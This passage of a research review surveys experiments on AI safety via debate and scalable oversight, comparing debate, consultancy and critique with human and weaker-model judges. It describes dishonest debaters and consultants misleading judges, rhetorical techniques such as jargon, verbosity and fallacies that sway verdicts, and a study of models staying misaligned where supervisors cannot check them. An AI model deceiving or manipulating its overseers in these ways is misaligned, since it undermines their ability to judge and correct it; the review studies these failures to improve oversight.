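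Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would have answered after reading the critique. Its average score on instruction-following rose from 62% to about 69%. On science questions, its score rose from 38% to a peak of 43% but was back at 39% after the last round. The training used only those critiques from the weak model that led to a correct revised answer, as judged against an answer key. On questions without an answer key, critiques could not be selected this way.

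### Using debate to improve the labels

Debate could help a strong model learn from a weak one by improving the weak model's labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had a strong model argue both sides of each question and gave the arguments to a small model as extra material while it learned from correct answers. The small model then labeled new examples to train the strong model. They also combined several small models, which handled long arguments better than one did.

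The combination gave better results on the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. This is evidence that a weak model can get useful information from a strong one it has no reason to trust. But weak labels already worked best on these tasks. Predicting which replies people prefer is harder, and ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered so little there. The weak model also has to be good enough to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

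### Which parts of the 2018 proposals are present

All of these experiments address the problem that debate and amplification were meant to solve, but most use little of either method. Lang and colleagues come closest to the structure of a debate, but their debaters supply material for labels and are not trained on whether they win. Jin and colleagues' critic does part of a debater's job, but it has no opponent and is not rewarded for exposing flaws. The chain of chess models resembles amplification's rounds, except that no model helps its supervisor reason. People supplied the judgement in the sandwiching experiment, while in most of the others a small model or an answer key did.

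The guarantee is also missing, and some evidence weighs against assuming one. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenkai Yang and others in which strong models behaved well on questions their weak supervisors understood but remained misaligned on questions the supervisors did not understand, a difference that a high average score could easily hide.

Leike is more hopeful. In his view, if researchers learn to bring out everything a model can do, they can use one model at full ability to monitor another of the same size, and very little of the second model's bad behavior should go undetected. That follows only if bad behavior is easier to detect than to produce, an assumption close to the one behind debate.

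## Debates judged by people

In the 2018 proposal, a person decides who won, so debate rewards honesty only if people usually side with the honest debater. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers could test this without waiting for better AI. Two people could stand in for the AIs, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Debaters have a reason to point out a judge's bias if the judge is willing to reconsider, but if the judge welcomes any evidence for what they already believe, debaters have a reason to supply it, true or not. Debate might therefore work for judges above some level of ability and make things worse for those below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, because the threshold could differ between questions,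 and they did not know whether people were above or below it.

A useful experiment needs a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. The false answer has to be plausible, and the full case for the true one has to be too long to fit into the debate. The judge also has to be able to check some of what the debaters say. If only the debaters saw a coin land, and one says heads and the other tails, the judge can't work out who is right from their arguments.

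The hardest condition to meet is that the debaters be skilled enough. Training depends on honesty being the winning strategy, but with debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them has learned to lie well. Practice and selection would help, but there might always be a better lie that nobody has found. In one of Irving and Askell's informal debates, the liar won because the judge had misunderstood the question, so they let the judge ask questions in the next one. Irving and Askell wrote in an announcement that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to run such experiments properly.

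### Arguments about a story the judge could skim

The first reading experiments came from New York University. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the QuALITY stories, the same kind of material as in the sandwiching experiment. Freelance writers read a whole story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, five times larger if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

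The 194 judges had 90 seconds for each question. Some saw only the story, some saw the story with both writers' quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges could click on a quotation to see its place in the text. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the study's tests for being tempting. On these, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with quotations, and 72% with quotations and arguments. Judges also did best with quotations but no arguments on the remaining questions. They knew that one of the two writers was misleading them, and in a survey afterwards nearly a quarter said that they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

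The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals, gave judges five minutes, and kept only the better half of the judges from a trial run. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. Both answers were that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, but one said to its masters and the other said to bounty hunters. The argument for the false answer was that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives in good condition. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

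The rebuttals did not help. Judges who had only the story and quotations were right 75% of the time. Judges who also read the opening arguments were right 73% of the time, and 72% after the rebuttals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers changed the pay so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers 13% to 14% of the time, with or without arguments.

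These results are only weak evidence against debate. The judges could look at the story and use the quotations to find the relevant passages, so the arguments may have had little to add. A judge who can search the text can also confirm within seconds that it contains no bounty hunters, whereas debate is meant for situations in which the judge can't check such a claim and has to trust someone else.

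### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote and the passages they quoted. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could mislead the judge about a passage's meaning but not its wording. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation.

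The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. A judge who ignores the arguments and says 50%, without requesting extra rounds, scores −1. One who reaches 90% for the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. The rule heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer, so a judge who gives the right answer only 5% scores below −4.

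For comparison, the researchers invented consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one of the two answers. The expert defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of ordinary RLHF, where a person rates an AI that may be misleading them and nobody argues against the AI. Later critics pointed out that forcing the expert to lie so often makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

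Michael and colleagues had 19 people debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. They played for months, saw the right answer after each debate, and competed on leaderboards, so they had more practice than the people in any of the other reading experiments. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used language models for all the debating. Their debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per turn. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

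| Share of correct verdicts | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people argue, people judge | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 argues, people judge | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo argues, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo argues, a language model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

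Debates between people were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. Judges scored −0.89 on average in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges were overconfident even in debates, where answers they gave a probability of 95% or more were right 88% of the time.

The difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months into the study and the set of debaters changed along the way. Khan and colleagues' result is more robust. They recruited 30 judges and, without using the right answers, kept 21 whose verdicts agreed with each other's and whose explanations were good. These judges gave 953 verdicts in the final test. Letting judges question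 the debaters did not affect accuracy, which is surprising given how much Irving and Askell's informal debate had suffered without such questions.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from, and ranked the debaters by how often they won. With a language model judging, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Stronger consultants led to less accurate verdicts. The debate result is the most encouraging one in the human and model experiments, since the 2018 proposal depends on honesty keeping its advantage as debaters improve.

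### Better evidence or better judgement

Hiding the text is a convenient way to create a gap in knowledge. The experimenters know the answer, the judge cannot guess it from general knowledge because the stories are fiction, and anyone can become an expert by reading for half an hour. But hiding the text also means that the judge needs to be shown passages from it. Two debaters with opposite aims will together quote the best passages for each side, while a lying consultant will leave out the decisive one. Debate could therefore improve verdicts by giving the judge better evidence, even if the judge was no better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

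This explanation fits many of the errors in consultancy. In 52% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found that this was the most common error in their consultancies too. Human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so the amount of evidence was not the problem. But consultants could choose passages that suited them, with no opponent to quote the rest.

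GPT-4's debates had no advantage over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' study. It debated poorly partly because it quoted so little, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Parrish and colleagues had earlier separated quotations from arguments and found that only the quotations helped. This suggests that delivering evidence explains a good part of the gain from debate. Arguments may still be useful when the text is hidden, because the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could see the story and may have needed arguments less.

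The 2018 proposal counted on opponents to reveal what a liar leaves out. This worked in Khan and colleagues' experiment because the quotations were certified. They acknowledge that without certification, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. They hope that debaters in other fields can cite trusted sources, run simulations or point to experimental data. Debaters will often be able to do so, but an AI may also know things that it can't trace to any source, which would leave both it and its opponent with nothing to quote.

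The judge in these experiments is also as good at reasoning as the debaters and lacks only access to the text. A person supervising a much more capable AI might have every relevant document and still be unable to understand them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had no stake in the answers to obscure science fiction questions. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. But people judging an AI's advice about medicine or politics will usually start with an opinion.

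In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and climate change to judge claims about those topics. Judges reached more accurate verdicts through debate between two AIs than through consultancy. Those with mainstream views improved more than skeptics did, which makes the average gain less reassuring because the skeptics most needed correcting.

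Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested simpler kinds of help with people who knew that an AI's answers were usually but not always right. They found no overall advantage, although showing arguments for both answers did help when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was false. This is typical of confirmation bias, in which people given an answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. A debate at least presents two answers, but a judge who leans toward one can do the same.

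Carro and colleagues designed the largest test of judges' prior beliefs, with 507 people in five experiments. They picked ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and asked each participant which of two general statements about a subject was true. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

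In one debate, the true statement was that the United States limited an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it funded research into such flights and then lost interest because they were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly passengers at such speeds. The participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident assertions.

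Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The final figure for debate, 53 of 92 people right, is close to what guessing would achieve. People flipping coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started out worse than guessing, because those with a false general belief picked the right specific statement only 20% of the time. If reading a debate had merely confused everyone into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

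How people changed their minds is better evidence that the debates conveyed some truth. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. If people had switched because they were randomly confused, both groups would have switched at about the same rate. That seems to have happened in consultancy, where 41% of those who began with the wrong answer and 44% of those who began with the right one switched.

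Including others who read the same sort of debate before taking part in a group discussion, there were 324 judges, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than guessing, but the liar still won about 4 debates in 10. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because the two groups started ten points apart and finished nine points apart, and a nine-point gap can easily arise by chance in groups this small.

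The study's highest figure for people, 65.3%, comes from weighted voting. Carro and colleagues took answers they had already collected, combined them into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence. A simple majority gave 62.5%, a difference of two groups. If 59% of individuals are right and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the simple majority's result. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before they talked and 62% afterwards.

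Language models did not benefit in the same way. Given the same debates and no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, debate helped only some of them, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

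Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts already, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon correct answers. This fits the hidden-text results, where a model without the story could learn its contents only from the debate.

### Rhetoric

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of informing the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately helped one debater exploit such weaknesses in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had a language model write a debate about each of four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. The judge had not read the story. Both sides had to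 stick to its facts, so the dishonest side could twist evidence but not invent it.

The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that the side presented first
- verbosity, which uses many more words to make the same case
- jargon, which borrows legal or forensic language to sound expert
- fallacies, which repeat a flawed pattern of reasoning such as a false dilemma

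Each technique was applied sometimes to the true accusation and sometimes to the false one. There were 64 manipulated debates and 4 originals, and each of 369 participants judged one of them. On average, a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study does not establish which technique works. The researchers also showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they wrote a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore shows what rhetoric can do after someone has searched for versions that work, and is little evidence of how often such rhetoric appears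 in ordinary debates. This selection matters little for judging the 2018 proposal, because a debater trained to win would search far more thoroughly.

Few participants could tell that a debate had been manipulated. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, and 49% reported it in the originals, which had no added bias. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it than everyone else (48% compared with 63%). Experience with debating or detective stories did not protect people from the manipulation, and neither did familiarity with the technique.

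Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. The honest side always opened in two of the stories and the dishonest side always opened in the other two, so the difference may be due to the first two stories being easier rather than to an advantage for speaking first.

A more basic limit of Liu and colleagues' study is that only one side used the techniques, so it did not test debates in which both sides did their best to manipulate the judge. In training, both debaters would learn whatever works on the judge. If rhetoric helps honest and dishonest debaters equally, the effects might roughly cancel, making debates unpleasant to read but the judge's decisions no less accurate. The danger is greater if dishonest debaters gain more from rhetoric, which is plausible because honest debaters already have good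 evidence to present.

### Whether the truth has the advantage

Debate is supposed to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie. With human judges, this seems to have held by a wide margin when debaters could produce certified quotations. When judges could rely only on what the debaters said, the margin was small or absent. It was 59% to 41% in Carro and colleagues' debates, and in Liu and colleagues' four original debates, with no rhetoric added, judges named the culprit only about half the time. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that checkable evidence caused the difference, but Irving and Askell's coin example suggests that it should matter a great deal.

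In Carro and colleagues' study, honest debaters won 59% of debates, and the liars, without any training, won 41%. If lies kept winning at that rate, honesty would earn more reward on average, and an AI could learn to prefer it over many thousands of debates, even with some wrong verdicts. But reinforcement learning would make the kinds of lies that won more common, so the average success of today's lies is a poor guide to how well the best lies would do after training.

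Some of the liars seem to have been unconvincing. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, because its clumsy lies gave it away. Human consultants deceived their judges in 40% of cases where they had to lie. Khan and colleagues likewise warn that their results might not carry over to a deceptive model, since theirs had been trained to be helpful and honest. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, people had time to look for tricks that beat the rules, and dishonest debaters found many.

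But the honest debaters were not very good either. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Better debaters and a rule against stopping early would prevent some of these mistakes. It is not known whether training would help the honest side more than the dishonest one. The main evidence that it would is that Khan and colleagues' debaters became more useful to the judge as they became more persuasive. However, that evidence comes mostly from picking the most persuasive of several drafts, 16 in the main tests, which is a far weaker pressure than millions of games of self-play.

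The debates were also much smaller than the ones Irving and colleagues had in mind, which follow one path through an argument too large for anyone to read. The judges read complete transcripts of a few hundred to about a thousand words. In the reading experiments, both debaters knew the whole story and could find any false claim about it, so obfuscated arguments could not arise.

The experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, whereas in the 2018 game the agents choose their own answers and may both tell the truth. An experiment that always assigns one debater to lie can measure how often the judge catches the lies, but not whether an AI rewarded by that judge would stop lying.

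## Debates judged by weaker language models

Comparing debate with consultancy on a single kind of question took months with human judges, and varying the task, the rules and the strength of the debaters requires far more verdicts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models in every role, including the judge's, making about five million model calls. The judge was usually weaker than the debaters, just as people would be weaker than the AI they supervise.

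Using a weaker language model as the judge removes the human judgement from which the AI was supposed to learn what people want. The loss matters less when a question has a known answer and the experiment only measures how often the judge finds it. Even then, a model may make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better than model judges in every format they tried. In the 2024 experiments, the model judges often chose an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other formats. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models give higher ratings to writing like their own.

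Some evidence suggests that replacing human judges with a language model is more reasonable for debate than for consultancy. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, reported that their team had GPT-4 judge the transcripts from Michael and colleagues' experiment, and that it agreed with the human judges much more often on debates than on consultancies. But those debaters were trying to persuade a person. Valentine expected that debaters who knew the judge was a language model would try a lot of strange strategies aimed at it.

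### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in skill

In the reading experiments, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the story. Kenton and colleagues added tasks that put the judge at other kinds of disadvantage. They took 128 questions from each of nine question sets and reduced every question to two possible answers. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for three rounds. The judge was Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 or Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

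| Tasks | The debaters' advantage | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three "extractive" sets, including the QuALITY stories | They can read and quote an article that the judge can't see | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
| Five "closed" sets: general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science | More knowledge and skill, but no hidden text | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
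| One "multimodal" set of college questions with images | None, because only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. The comparison with the judge alone is more important, because a supervision method should at least improve on having no help. Debate clearly improved on the judge alone only when it gave the judge text they couldn't otherwise see, and even then, every judge did better by reading the article directly. This fits the suspicion from the experiments with people that much of debate's benefit comes from delivering evidence.

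On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all.

Changing the rules made little difference to accuracy, and one round worked as well as three. Having the debater write four drafts and submit the most persuasive did not make verdicts more accurate. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign, because picking persuasive drafts roughly approximates training a debater to win. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate, perhaps because weaker judges relied on their own reasoning when the debaters' reasoning was better.

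Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters with the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results against each other. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. On extractive tasks, judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters had higher ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found, though the effect was smaller. Closed tasks showed no clear trend, so this result, the most encouraging from the reading experiments, may not extend far beyond reading tasks.

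As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, honesty training may have made the models worse at arguing for false answers, which would make debate look more effective than it is. But developers had trained the models mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate was an unfamiliar task, and this may have made debate look less effective. Kenton and colleagues thought a little training as a judge might be enough for models to do better with a debate than when answering alone.

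### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Assigning answers at random is also an odd way to use an AI, since people normally let an adviser choose what to recommend.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed training an AI to pick an answer and write a justification, with a reward equal to the probability the judge then gives to that answer. After training, the user takes whatever answer the AI picks. If true answers are easier to make convincing than false ones, even an AI with the goal of deceiving its judge has to give true answers to earn the reward.

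Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate as well. Suppose a judge scores answers by how convincing they are, and true answers average 52 while false ones average 50, but each score can move unpredictably by 30 points. A debate compares just two of these scores, so the true answer wins only slightly more than half the time. An AI that chooses its own answer can learn over many questions that true answers score better on average, and then choose the true answer every time. Choosing also helps when the answer depends on a long calculation, because an open consultant can do the calculation before picking a side. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to calculate honestly, since the result may support the other side.

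One researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments defended random assignment in the comments. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time, without providing any supervision. Under random assignment, that judge would be right only 50% of the time, which makes it easier to measure how much a judge learns. The researcher also pointed out that an AI trained by debate would choose its own answers too, so open debate is the fair comparison for open consultancy.

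Akbir Khan disputed the assumption that an answer is equally convincing in any format. For example, Khan could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept either, but in a debate the judge has to compare them. And if false answers are more convincing, an AI allowed to choose its answer can mislead the judge every time. Roger replied that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but that experiments would have to show when this starts to matter. When false answers are more convincing, randomly assigning the AI's answer does no better than tossing a coin.

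Kenton and colleagues compared open versions of both formats. They reused existing transcripts, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The model's answer was right for 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. In open debate, a second copy of the model had to argue against that answer.

Judges believed the open consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their verdicts were barely more accurate than the consultant's own answers. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Overall, debate did worse than open consultancy on extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse with debate.

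An invented example shows why lower judge accuracy might be acceptable. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 80 of the right answers and rejects 3 of the 16 wrong ones, so 83 verdicts are correct. In open debate, it accepts 71 right answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, so 80 verdicts are correct. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, consultancy rewards 13 wrong answers and debate rewards only 7. A developer who mostly wants to avoid reinforcing the AI's mistakes might prefer debate.

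The first version of these results understated open consultancy's accuracy. After Roger asked questions, the researchers looked for errors and found that they had selected transcripts using the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's. They corrected their forum post, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in July 2024. Roger was not surprised that open consultancy still failed when the consultant was mistaken, because it is a way to find out what a model believes and cannot catch the model's errors. The experiment couldn't test Roger's main question, whether an AI trained to be convincing would keep arguing for what it believes.

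### How success changes with the gap in ability

The judges and debaters in these experiments were fairly close in ability. To study larger differences, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success depends on the gap. They had many language models judge debates between many others, with 20 questions from each of four question sets, and gave every model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. If the judge's rating is G and the debaters' is H, the formula for the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is:

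chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which replies people prefer, as a measure of general ability. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no harder to judge as debaters, as one would expect if the honest debater and the liar improve together. On the fourth set, judging hardly improved with general ability either.

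Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. For a final model 400 points above the first judge, they predict that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps. The predicted success rate falls as the gap grows.

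That figure was by far the highest of the four games in the study, but it is weak evidence for debate because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the scores of all the models in the study spanned only 274 points. The prediction might be too high or too low, but as it stands, it gives no reason to expect that debate lets a judge supervise a much more capable model.

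### When a critic helps a weak judge

Among the more recent experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the clearest gains on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In its proposer-critic debates, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then write rebuttals, and a weaker model rules on whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

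The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers could check automatically whether each solution was right, so they could measure the judge's mistakes.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that really were correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. F1 combines them:

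F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the verdict "incorrect" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 is low for a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
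|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16 points because the result for the larger Qwen pair depended on the judge's instructions. They first instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and check the solution independently. In consultancy, where the proposer has no opponent, this seems to have led the judge to overrule correct solutions. Simpler instructions raised the consultancy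 score and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points.

For the three pairs that improved, the gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate reduced the share they approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In training, approving a wrong solution is usually the more harmful mistake, because it rewards the model for bad reasoning. The extra computation does not explain the gain, at least on code, because adding a second consultant that solved the problem independently did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smallest judge worse.

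Two conditions separated the pairs that gained from those that didn't. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better. The debater model in every pair was better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so that alone was not enough.

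The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the judges' written reasoning. The gpt-oss judge had worked something out for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31% in debate. For the weakest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. For the three pairs that gained, it stayed above 90% in debate. Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone.

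Later figures cast doubt on how much checking the judges did. In a rewritten post from June 2026, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Solutions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but the researchers conclude that the judge was likely "rubber stamping". When they replaced this judge with a much stronger one, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but the debate score hardly changed (0.833 to 0.837). This pattern would be expected if the judge mostly adopted the critic's opinion in debates.

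Adopting the critic's opinion may be fine for labeling solutions today, since it improves the labels if the critic is usually right. But a judge that follows a mistaken critic would probably follow a dishonest one too. In every pair, the judge and debaters also came from the same company, and usually from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a critic would never expose.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. For the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round worked as well as three. The recommendation is therefore to have one model answer, another criticize the answer once, and a third judge it. Rebuttals might still matter in training, but neither study tested that.

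The June post adds competition mathematics for three of the pairs. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair (0.690 to 0.535) and for gpt-oss (0.746 to 0.682), but not significantly for the smaller Qwen pair. That makes five gains over consultancy in eight combinations of models and task. However, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it was given only the solution, without a defense or critic. The proposer's defense lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about the same level. Full debate improved macro-F1 by more than a point over judging the solution alone in only four of the eight combinations.

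Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, worried in a comment on the post that macro-F1 favored debate, because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often and lopsided verdicts lower the score. For the larger Qwen pair's code problems, Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score if they guessed at random but approved solutions as often as the real judges did. The scores were 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so this bias accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap.

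The published gains in plain accuracy are smaller, at about 11 points for each of the two pairs that judged puzzles and 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, the same pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy. Debate therefore helps these models, but how much it helps depends a good deal on the weight one gives to catching wrong answers.

The results also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to make judges approve 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark, and an automated review found problems with 57% of the tasks. In some cases, the judge correctly approved code that did what the task asked but failed a faulty test. The researchers dropped BigCodeBench from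 the main experiments.

### Choosing answers that survive criticism

Arcadia Alignment, a group studying scalable oversight, used sampling instead of training to approximate what happens when a model learns to please the judge. Experiments on fixed solutions can't show this. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored every exchange. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring solution from a random sample of up to 20 and checked how often the selected solution was correct. A larger sample selects more strongly for whatever the judge likes, roughly as longer training would.

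Suppose the judge gives solution A a score of 0.9 and solution B a score of 0.8. With no critic, A wins. If the most damaging critique lowers A to 0.3 and B only to 0.7, B wins. If A's high score came from a mistake by the judge, the critic has kept the model from benefiting from that mistake.

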